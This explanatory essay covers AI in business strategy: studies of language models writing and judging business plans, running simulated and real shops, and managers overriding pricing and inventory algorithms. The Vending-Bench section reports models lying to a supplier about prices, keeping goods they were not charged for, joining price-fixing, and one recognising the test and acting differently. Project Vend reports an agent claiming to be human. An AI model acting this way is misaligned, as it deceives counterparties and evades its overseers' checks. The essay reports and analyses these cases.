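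The results are also hard to interpret when they arrive. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) lists delayed and noisy feedback among the reasons strategy is difficult. If a firm enters a market just before a recession and loses money, it may have chosen badly or been unlucky. Amazon could test its ordering system on 10,000 randomly assigned products, but a firm can't both merge with a competitor and stay independent to see which works better.

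People also disagree about what a strategy should achieve. One shareholder may want steady dividends, another may want to sell the company, and the chief executive may want it to grow. Someone who tells a model to maximise profit over five years has already decided much of what the strategy should achieve.

Finally, a strategy's success depends partly on what rivals do. Suppose three coffee chains ask the same model where to open a branch, and it recommends the same town to all three, though the town has enough customers for only one branch. The advice would have been right if only one chain had received it.

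### Writing and judging business plans

Csaszar and colleagues ran two studies with GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old. The first used ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European accelerator, a programme that gives start-ups money and mentoring. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. For each plan, the model read the entrepreneur's description of the problem and wrote the rest, including the solution, the market and how to reach customers. The researchers also used a language model to correct the spelling and grammar in the entrepreneurs' plans, so that language errors would not affect the ratings. Then 250 people with investment experience each rated ten plans without knowing which ones a model had written.

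The model's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, and evaluators were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the accelerator. The whole advantage in scores came from applications the accelerator had rejected, where the model's version scored 0.29 standard deviations higher. The model's plans scored about the same as the accepted applications.

That is impressive for such an old model, but the entrepreneurs had already found the problem to solve, which may be the hardest part. Ten plans is also a very small sample, and a different ten might have given a different result. The evaluators broadly agreed with the accelerator, rating the applications it accepted higher than those it rejected, but they judged only documents, and nobody built the companies that the model described.

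The second study tested whether the model could judge plans by having it score 138 entries in a start-up competition, using the same criteria as the panel of venture capitalists and private investors. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' average, compared with about 0.25 between individual judges. That comparison overstates the model's advantage, because an average is less erratic than one person's opinion. If pairs of judges correlate at 0.25, one judge should correlate at about 0.38 with the average of four others. The model was therefore closer to the panel than a typical judge would be, but by less than the gap between 0.52 and 0.25.

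Agreement also varied by topic, from a high of 0.57 on a plan's financials to a low of 0.21 on how innovative the idea was. A firm that used such a model to screen ideas would therefore differ most from its human judges on originality. The study did not check whether the model's or the judges' scores better predicted success, so it is unclear whether that would be a loss.

Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, also compared language models with human experts. They used two sets of 60 business models, one written by AI and the other submitted to a competition, and varied the language model, its assigned role and the wording of the request. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combined rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

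In the beer game, by contrast, asking one model the same question many times did not help, probably because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. A manager who wants a second opinion from AI should therefore probably change both the model and the question.

### Running a simulated company

In newer tests, models carry out a strategy as well as write one. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts a language-model agent in charge of an imaginary software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales records. Customers' tastes drift, and competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect.

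Most models went bankrupt in the simulation. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than the starting $1 million in the best of their three runs, and even they did not reliably make a profit. Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things early, built up cash reserves and then became passive, and partway through the simulation it had no customers left. Claude Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy and kept a smaller customer base throughout.

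All of the models earned less than a simple program that followed fixed rules. This counts less against the models if the people who wrote the rules knew how the simulated market worked, since no real manager has that advantage. Even so, it suggests that the models could have earned much more. The test dates from June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and other stronger models came out.

*CEO Arena* (September 2026) adds competition. Eight language models and a rule-based chief executive ran competing companies in 27 simulated markets, again for 500 days. The rule-based program never went bankrupt and came fourth, behind three language models. Its average score was negative, so at least six of the nine competitors had negative averages.

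The gap between planning and adapting also appears in other research. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites recent tests in which leading models produced coherent strategies but struggled to adjust them, respond to competitors or find a position that set the firm apart, all of which depend on what other people do.

### How executives react to the same advice

If a model proposes a strategy, the outcome may depend on which executive receives it. Philip Meissner and Christoph Keding asked 140 senior American executives how likely they were to invest in a new technology that could open up business opportunities, and how much they would invest. They told every executive that an AI system had recommended the investment. Executives with some decision-making styles invested up to 18% more than others, according to *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* in MIT Sloan Management Review.

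Meissner and Keding divide the executives into three types. *Sceptics* decline to follow the recommendation because they want to understand the details and keep control. *Interactors* weigh it against their own view. *Delegators* largely hand the decision over to the machine, sometimes so that they can blame it if things go wrong. Executives who normally put off decisions were happy to delegate, while those who usually analyse problems systematically were reluctant to.

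The 18% may have little to do with AI. ESCP Business School, where Meissner teaches, quotes Keding as saying that people behave the same way whether or not AI is involved. Some executives may invest more than others whoever advises them. The decision was also hypothetical and had no known right answer, so the study can't show whether the sceptics were too stubborn or the delegators too trusting.

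It does show a problem with relying on "human approval" as a safeguard. Two firms could buy the same system and adopt the same approval rule, yet make different investments because a delegator runs one and a sceptic runs the other. Meissner and Keding recommend that people with different styles make these decisions as a team. That seems sensible, although their experiment tested individuals, not teams.

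### AI board members

When a company announces that an AI system has joined its board, it matters whether the system can vote or only advise. A system with a vote decides the outcome if the human directors split evenly, while an advisory system only supplies analysis. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, has used the company's AI program, Einstein, as an adviser in executive meetings and credits it with reducing bias and office politics. Salesforce sells AI products under the Einstein name, so his praise also promotes them.

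A company's announcement that it has given software a seat on its board may be only publicity. The seat is probably for show if nobody has to respond to, or even record, a software recommendation that differs from the directors' view. But software without a vote can still have a lot of influence. If all the directors read only its summary of a proposed merger, that summary may affect the decision more than one vote in seven would. A later section covers directors' legal duties when they rely on such advice.

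### Project Vend

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to choose the stock, set prices and avoid going bankrupt.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the project's second phase, reports that the AI shopkeeper, Claudius, at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

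For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models and gave Claudius better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, check suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. They also required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, which led to higher prices, longer waits and more realistic promises. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business added machines in New York and London.

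Anthropic considers the procedures among the most useful changes. That is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate their effect, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed during the same period and customers had begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

The second phase also included an AI manager called Seymour Cash, whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. This is one of the few real examples of an AI agent acting as the approver. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than a discount does. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money despite its manager.

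Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Seymour tended to miss what Claudius missed. In one case, an employee proposed agreeing in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to buy in January. Seymour suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

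People still did a lot of the work, including stocking the shelves, delivering goods and getting the agents out of awkward situations. Claudius once tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and another employee had to explain that it had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius also had no access to a payment system, so a person had to approve every purchase.

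The agents did worse with less friendly customers. In a test at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, two agents, one running the kiosk and one acting as chief executive, started with $1,000. According to Futurism, they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. The journalists had manipulated the kiosk agent into giving away its stock, so the test is a poor guide to ordinary trading but a good one to what happens when customers discover that an agent is easily fooled.

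### A shop with employees

In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude, a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and two human employees to manage (Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026)). Luna chooses the products, sets the prices and plans the shifts.

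*У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, the Ukrainian site bzh.life's summary of a Bloomberg report, describes how Luna, the AI running a San Francisco shop, found painters online, briefed them by phone and paid them. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend. The shop had lost about $13,000 by then, and Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day in sales to break even.

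Rent alone is about $250 a day, and the whole lease will cost $270,000, far more than Luna's budget. Andon Labs decided to open a shop and committed to the lease, so Luna did not make the most important strategic choices. The founders say they want to learn where agents fail, not build a chain of shops. The losses are therefore weak evidence on whether an agent could run a business that people had chosen for its profits.

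Managing staff has also required human help. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written. Andon Labs is the legal employer, and its staff handle personnel matters, such as sorting out pay when Luna cancels a shift.

By September the shop still seemed to be struggling. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a reporter's visit in its headline as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". The reporter may have come at a quiet time, but the losses also suggest that the shop was struggling.

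### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also runs *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which different models can attempt the same task. An agent operates a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business.

These are some of the results from September 2026:

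| Model | Average final balance | Cost of running the model for the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | not given |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the newer results and the costs. Astra earns $14,205 and Sol $13,824 after the starting $500 and the cost of the model are subtracted, so most of Astra's lead disappears.

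The record has risen by about $822 a month, but a newer model doesn't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. Models also seem to have plenty of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, four times Astra's result, though an ordinary shopkeeper might earn far less.

One model's result raises doubts about the test itself. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified the simulation and recalled details from the research paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, the model treated the event as a possible trick. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth. A model that has identified a test may behave differently in a real shop, for better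 or worse.

### What the score leaves out

Project Vend's agents were too generous, while several models in Vending-Bench were too ruthless. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing arrangements in all six of its games against other agents. Opus 5.5 considered such deals about thirty times and rejected them all.

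The instructions encourage cheating by telling the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. A real supplier might stop dealing with a customer who lied, and a real price-fixing agreement could end in court. Cheating isn't necessary for a high score, however, since Astra came first and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

A person who approved each purchase would probably not notice the lie about the soda, because the order would show what looks like a good price, $1.00 a can, and the false claim would be in an earlier email. To catch it, the approver would have to read the agent's emails, or at least a random sample of them.

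### Letting the agent choose the business

In all of these shops and simulations, people decided what kind of business the agent would run. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come up with their own business ideas and try to make money from real customers. Their ventures include a same-day funeral programme service and a fast translation service.

In early December 2026, all 15 ventures on the project's page were losing money. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, and ten had sold nothing. Most new businesses lose money at first, and these had spent very little, so it is too early to call them failures. They also had to attract customers to new websites, a problem Vending-Bench largely removes because its simulated vending machine already has customers who will buy if the products and prices are reasonable.

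## Do managers overrule the machine, and does it pay when they do?

Managers often overrule algorithms, in some firms about half the time. Some do it out of habit and others because they know something the algorithm doesn't. Field experiments conflict on whether the firm gains. People's changes lowered profit by almost 6% in an experiment with car parts, but raised it by almost 5% in a later one at a spare-parts chain. People could change different things in the two experiments, and they generally did better with new products than with established ones.

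### Clearance sales at Zara

At the end of each season, the fashion retailer Zara holds a clearance sale that lasts ten to twelve weeks. One manager per country decides each week which products to mark down and by how much. In 2008 Zara tried out software that forecasts demand and proposes the prices that should bring in the most revenue over the whole sale. Clearance revenue rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries. Zara then extended the software to its other countries but left the final decision to the managers. Because the managers' pay rose with revenue, Zara expected them to follow the proposals without being forced.

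Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found in *Believing in Analytics* that managers at Zara often overrode the markdowns its software proposed. In the winter sale of 2010, adherence to the software's proposals was 61.0% in countries where Zara owns the shops and 46.4% in countries where a franchise partner owns them. Most overrides were price cuts. The median markdown was zero in the software's proposals and about 20% in the managers' decisions.

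The managers largely followed the rule they had used before the software arrived. They divided the remaining stock by weekly sales to see how long it would last, and cut the price if it would outlast the sale. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock. But selling more can reduce revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 jumpers left and would sell 70 at €20 or all 100 at €12. The higher price brings in €1,400, compared with €1,200 at the lower price, but it also leaves 30 jumpers visibly unsold.

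Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that managers gave too much weight to stock because it was more visible than revenue. Their data fit this explanation. In countries with Zara's own shops, each extra week of stock made an override about 0.9 percentage points more likely. One week's effect is small compared with the average override rate of 39%, but some products had many weeks more stock than others.

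Workload had opposite effects in the two groups. Managers set hundreds of prices a week, and they used to save work by giving two sets of products the same price, after which Zara's rules required them to keep the prices together. Each additional price category in a product group made managers of Zara's own shops 2.6 percentage points more likely to override a proposal, but franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. The first group worked together at headquarters and may have felt a need to prove themselves, while franchise managers could rely on the software without anyone comparing them with colleagues. This explanation is speculative, and the franchise result is statistically weak. Still, overload can lead people to return to old habits rather than rubber-stamp proposals.

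Zara changed the software's display twice. In 2011 it began showing managers their clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. This had no clear effect on adherence. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week and product group a year earlier, so a manager who saw 43 next to last year's 47 could tell that she had fallen behind. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with Zara's own shops.

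Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised experiment, and something else may have changed in the franchise countries in 2012. Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by almost 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that difference would probably have appeared without the display, because unusually high and low figures tend to move back towards the average, but this can't explain the overall rise. Revenue also improved as adherence rose, but the study does not test whether individual overrides had been costing Zara money.

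### Overrides that correct the software

Zara's managers overrode the software to pursue a goal they were not paid for, but in some other firms managers overrode it because it left out something that mattered. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 combinations of product and shop in five supermarkets. The managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones because they had to deal with the cost of handling goods in the shop, which the software did not account for. If 600 boxes are due on Friday and 200 on Tuesday, and the staff can unpack 400 a day, it makes sense to order 200 of Friday's boxes early.

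The researchers improved the software with a method that learned from the managers' overrides. The method spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. Like the programs that copied the metals salespeople, it benefited from applying people's judgement more consistently than they did.

*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) studied a similar idea in warehouse packing. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, describe it as an algorithm that predicts how workers will depart from its proposals and takes this into account. For example, if packers always swap a tightly fitting box for a larger one, the software could propose the larger box in the first place.

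In other cases the proposal may be good for the firm but a nuisance for the person carrying it out. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, tested an algorithm that chose which drinks to stock in Tokyo-area vending machines and updated its estimates weekly from sales data. It raised revenue in simulations but not in the field experiment, because workers mostly ignored its advice, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST (2023). An earlier summary, HKUST (2022), reports that workers mainly blamed the extra work. They had to take out the old drinks and put in the new ones, so a worker could ignore a proposal even while thinking it was right.

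High-performing workers ignored the advice more often than others. Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict the sales of new drinks and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting estimates. Some workers became more willing to follow the advice, and high performers were now more likely than others to follow it. Using the workers' predictions may have improved the advice, or just made them feel that it was partly theirs.

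### Is this algorithm aversion?

These examples show why a low adherence rate is poor evidence of algorithm aversion. Zara's managers were attached to an old rule, the supermarket managers had costs that the software ignored, and the vending workers wanted to avoid extra work, so they might have rejected the same proposals from a colleague.

A proper test gives people identical advice and varies only whether they think it comes from a person or a machine. The results are mixed. In the research that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca review, people were more averse to algorithms when outcomes were uncertain or the task was subjective, and less averse when they could make small changes to the result. Other studies found *algorithm appreciation*, in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, sometimes even when it was wrong. For example, the Alibaba warehouse workers rated their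 assignments as fairer when the assignments seemed to come from a machine.

The remedy also depends on the reason for the override. Teaching people to trust algorithms would not get the supermarket's boxes unpacked any faster, and a more accurate forecast would not have helped much with the vending workers if they objected to the labour.

### Do people override the right proposals?

A manager who overrides half of all proposals could still improve the firm's results if she chose the bad half. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment in one chain, suggests that store managers did nearly the opposite. They delayed orders the software proposed, placed orders when it proposed none, and often increased the quantities. They departed from the software most when it was most precise and least when it was least precise.

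The paper calls this the *compliance trap*. It probably happens because managers trust their own judgment when demand is steady and forecasting looks easy, but rely on the software when demand is hard to predict, so they intervene most where there is least to gain.

Managers at a car-parts retailer were somewhat better at choosing when to overrule the software. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, by the accounting researcher Jen Choi and three co-authors, covers decisions about which parts in one product category to stock in which shops. Managers overrode about 48% of the software's proposals. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and 5.7% higher for parts with volatile demand. In both cases the software had less useful information, and overrides tended to help.

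Their overall record was much worse. In 38% of all decisions, managers overrode a proposal that they probably should have left alone, and in another 10% they failed to change one that they could have improved. Since they overrode 48% in total, only about 10 of every 48 overrides were justified. Roughly 20% of the proposals needed changing, and managers changed about half of those, but they also changed almost half of the proposals that were fine. On these rounded figures, their overrides were barely better targeted than chance.

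Managers also gave in to outside pressure when they had no better knowledge of demand. Some of the shops were independently owned, and their owners wanted to tie up less cash in stock and suspected that the software was a sales ploy. Managers overrode proposals for these shops no more often than for the firm's own, but 37% of the overrides reduced stock, compared with 7% for the firm's own shops. These reductions tended to be worse decisions because the rejected parts would often have sold.

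### A year of overrides at a car-parts retailer

To find out whether overrides pay, a firm has to carry out some of them, ignore others and compare the results. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) did this with another group of car-parts buyers in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*. The retailer's software used car registrations, the weather and sales histories to find parts that weren't worth their shelf space, and proposed removing them. The buyers rejected more than half of these proposals.

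For 12 months the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others, and the researchers decided at random which shops went in each group. The experiment covered more than 30,000 products. Shops that followed the overrides made 5.77% less profit, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*. But for products new to the market, following the overrides raised profit by over 23%.

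The explanation is probably that the buyers know things the software doesn't. A new part has no sales history for the software to learn from. While a car is under warranty, dealers repair it and buy the parts directly from the manufacturers, so the retailer's own sales don't show which parts are wearing out. But the manufacturers know, and the researchers learned in interviews that the buyers talk to them all the time.

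The buyers' success with new products did little for the overall result because most of the parts were established products. It seems best to let buyers override proposals for new products and leave the rest to the software. This should beat both full automation and full discretion, but not necessarily by much. If new products bring in 3% of profit, a 23% gain on them adds only 0.7% to the total.

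### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

In a later experiment, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele let merchants at a spare-parts chain adjust a forecast that the inventory algorithm then used to make its decisions (*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, 2025). On average, profit was 4.92% *higher* than with no human intervention. The experiment involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products, 521 of them in their growth stage, according to the paper's *Web Appendix*.

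Changing the forecast lets a person add what she knows and leave the calculation to the software. In the earlier replenishment example, expected demand of 100 units a week led to a target of about 125. Suppose a buyer learns that expected demand has risen to 150. If she corrects the forecast, the software raises the target to about 175. If she instead overrides the target with 150, she uses her information but removes the safety stock, and the chance of running out rises to 50%.

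The two experiments can't establish that firms should let people change forecasts but not decisions, because they also differed in other ways. In the first, people reacted to proposals to remove products and may have been reluctant to give up products they had once chosen. A fair comparison would randomly assign buyers of similar products to change either the forecast or the decision.

The 2025 experiment also showed that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily raise profits. Running out of stock often costs more than having some left over, so a merchant who slightly overestimates demand for profitable parts could make the forecast less accurate but still earn the firm more money.

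An older, widely cited study by Fildes and colleagues (2009) examined forecasts at four supply-chain companies. As Baek and colleagues summarise it, small changes to the software's forecasts tended to reduce their accuracy, while larger ones tended to improve it. People probably need a good reason to double a forecast, such as a planned promotion, but may raise it by 3% because it looks a little low. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, advises firms to limit such adjustments.

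A firm could act on this by rejecting any change smaller than, say, 10%, but it would be risky to adopt that rule without testing it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite another study in which only small departures from the prescribed policy helped. People could also get around the rule by making their small changes larger.

### Blocking price cuts at Zalando

The online fashion retailer Zalando tested whether software could distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Its pricing algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. The resulting price takes effect by default, but category managers, who each specialise in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it with a lower one. During the period studied, overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

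These managers know about fashion trends that are hard to put into data. But they set the same discount in every country because they have too many products to consider each market separately. If a jacket sells badly in Germany but well in Sweden, a discount meant to clear the German stock also needlessly reduces revenue in Sweden.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, first tested the overrides that looked worst. For each override, they used existing forecasts to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. They selected the half in which the manager's price compared least favourably, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, they blocked the overrides on a random part of these products, without telling the managers who had proposed them. They assigned similar products in clusters,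 because otherwise a discount on one dress might have taken sales from a similar dress in the comparison group.

Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30%. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The profit increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because the products had been earning so little. For some of them, the estimated profit with the overrides was negative. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a clearance discount, because a jacket that Zalando doesn't sell this week may need an even bigger discount at the end of the season.

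The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked all overrides in the treatment group. For products with overrides, prices rose by about 14% and revenue fell by 38%, with no statistically significant change in profit. But the overrides varied in quality. When the researchers blocked overrides that their forecasts rated above the median, profit fell. Blocking those rated below the median seemed to raise profit, but this could have been chance.

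Huelden and colleagues think the best overrides succeed partly because they go beyond the algorithm's safety limits. Zalando restricts how much the algorithm can change a price from one week to the next, in case a forecast is badly wrong. If a style suddenly goes out of fashion, the right discount may be larger than the algorithm is allowed to propose. A manager can then exceed the limit and use the forecast to check her judgement.

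Such a filter can block good overrides because it relies on the data the software already has. The manager who ordered extra pallets of olive oil because a rival shop was closing had information that the software might lack. Without it, the software would predict that the extra pallets were a mistake, and a strict filter would block her order. Zalando's results show that the filter was useful on average, but a firm should give people a way to explain overrides that the filter has blocked.

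### Limiting the number of overrides

A firm can also cap the number of overrides and let people decide how to use them. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested this at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines. An algorithm decided how much to restock. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to have no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two reductions per machine each time.

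| Arrangement | Stock compared with no overrides | Sales compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | no detectable harm |

Unlimited overrides seem to lose the retailer money. Suppose a machine sells goods worth 1,000 yuan a month at a 30% margin and holds stock worth 500 yuan. The fall in sales costs about 43 yuan of profit a year. The fall in stock frees about 10 yuan, which saves only 2 yuan a year if holding stock costs 20% of its value annually. Less spoilage and less carrying might save more, but they would have to save about 41 yuan a year to make up the difference.

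With the limit, workers chose better products to override, presumably because a worker with only two reductions has to decide which doubts are worth acting on. If she knows that the office next to the machine will be empty for a week, she will probably reduce the fresh sandwiches rather than the crisps. The limit also prevents her from reducing every delivery just to have less to carry, although the published summary doesn't say whether workers did this.

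The gains were largest for experienced workers, for products on which workers had stronger incentives, and for products in their growth stage. The last result matches the car-parts experiment. In a simulation, a policy tailored to individual cases increased the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but the retailer has not yet tested the policy in the field.

The limit costs little and needs no change to the algorithm. But most of its advantage over unlimited overrides comes from avoiding lost sales, and a ban on overrides would avoid them too. Its advantage over a ban is the 1.28% reduction in stock. On the invented figures above, that reduction is worth little more than 1 yuan per machine a year, so the case for keeping the human depends heavily on spoilage and labour costs.

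A fixed limit can also go wrong on unusual days. If a school closes unexpectedly, the worker may need to stock less of almost every product in the vending machine outside it. A sensible rule would let her exceed the limit if she first reports a reason, perhaps with a check on how often she does so.

### Approving each order or giving occasional guidance

Baek and colleagues compared ways of combining people with a language model. They first built *InventoryBench*, a set of 1,320 ordering problems, 600 based on past sales of H&M clothing and the rest on artificial data. The score is profit as a share of what a firm would earn if it met all demand and had no stock left over.

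No people took part in this first test. A standard formula scored 0.445, and a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) scored 0.494. When the model was given the formula's proposal before deciding, the score rose to 0.538. The model was better at detecting a shift in demand or predicting that swimwear sells in summer, while the formula was better at tracking orders in transit. When demand varied only at random, the formula did better because the model mistook random variation for trends.

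The classroom experiment used only three of these problems. The 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for one product at a time, and each was meant to try three arrangements. These were the average scores, together with those of the formula and the model without people:

| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the formula's proposal | 0.466 |
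| Language model that sees the formula's proposal | 0.482 |
| A person who sees both proposals and the model's reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model, with written guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who made each decision improved on the model, but people who gave occasional guidance did not. One likely reason is timing. In one of the three problems, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on the way, and the model didn't always detect the error. A person who approved each order could correct the quantity at once, whereas a person who gave guidance had to wait for the next pause, and the model might still not apply it correctly. The researchers note that better models or more frequent guidance could narrow the gap or even reverse it.

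The average score can rise even if nobody working with the model beats both her own solo score and the model's, because weak players may copy the model while strong players ignore it. To test whether anyone beat both, the researchers compared the whole distribution of scores. Suppose 70% of people would score below 0.5 even if each got the better of her own solo score and the model's. If only 40% of people working with the model score below 0.5, at least 30% must have beaten both scores.

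Using this method, Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 60% of people gained in the first problem, 30% in the second and 36% in the third. Only the first figure is really convincing. The game produced 187 results for nine combinations of problem and arrangement, or about 21 each. Two groups of 21 people from the same population would differ by about 17% on this measure by chance. The average individual gain was also clearly positive only in the first problem. It was slightly negative in the second, where the model did well by itself.

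### Why do the studies disagree?

Baek and colleagues contrast their result with *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It found that teams of people and AI often fail to beat the better of the two working alone. This is a stricter test than most firms need. Zalando wants to know whether its managers improve on the algorithm, not whether they would do even better without it. The 2025 forecasting experiment doesn't contradict the meta-analysis either, because it compared merchants who used the algorithm with the algorithm alone and didn't measure how well merchants did without it.

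Private information explains some of the remaining disagreement. A person who has only the same data as the software will mostly add inconsistency, but one who also knows why a part is wearing out can add useful information. Such knowledge tends to matter more for new products, because the software has little data on them, but a ten-year-old product can also suddenly need human attention if its main supplier goes bankrupt.

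The choice of cases also affects the results. If Zalando had stopped after its first experiment, which included only the overrides predicted to do worst, it might have concluded that managers should never change a price. The classroom experiment probably overstates the value of overrides, because its formula could not account for seasons or lost orders and so left people obvious mistakes to correct. The car-parts software already used registrations and weather data, so buyers had less to add.

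Working conditions differed too. The students in the classroom could give one product their full attention, and none of them had to unload the boxes or please a shop owner. A buyer with 300 orders to approve may recognise a lost shipment just as easily, but only if she looks at that line. The 0.534 is therefore better evidence of what people can add when they are attentive than of what they will add on a busy day.

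A firm can get a more relevant answer by ignoring a random share of its own managers' overrides and comparing the results with those of the overrides it follows. It should tell managers that this may happen. It should also keep the share small, because a buyer who expects to be overruled, like the subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's theory, has less reason to call the manufacturer and ask which parts are failing.

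## When is a person's approval worth its cost?

A buyer's overrides may raise profit by less than her salary if most of the proposals she checks were already fine. Whether review pays depends on how often the algorithm is wrong, how well the reviewer can tell good proposals from bad ones, and how much each kind of mistake costs.

### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a share e of an algorithm's proposals are bad. A reviewer catches a share d of the bad ones, but also wrongly overturns a share f of the good ones. A bad proposal that goes through costs the firm L, a wrongful override costs M, and each review costs c. Review pays if

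e × d × L > (1 − e) × f × M + c.

The left side is the loss that review avoids. The right side is the damage the reviewer does plus the cost of her time.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of bad proposals (d) and wrongly overturns 5% of good ones (f). Each bad proposal she catches saves the firm 100 (L), each good one she overturns costs it 20 (M), and each review costs 1 (c). If 5% of proposals are bad, then out of 1,000 she catches 30 of the 50 bad ones, which saves 3,000. She also overturns about 48 good ones, which costs 950, and her time costs 1,000, so the firm gains 1,050. If the algorithm improves until only 1% of its proposals are bad, she catches six of the 10 bad ones, which saves 600. She still overturns about 50 good ones, which costs 990, and her time still costs 1,000, so the firm loses 1,390. Her review breaks even when about 3.3% of proposals are bad.

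In the second case, faster review would not be enough to make approval worth its cost; the reviewer would also have to become more accurate. Even if her time were free, the machine's error rate at break-even would be 1.6%, because when 1% of proposals are bad, she overturns more than eight good ones for every bad one she catches.

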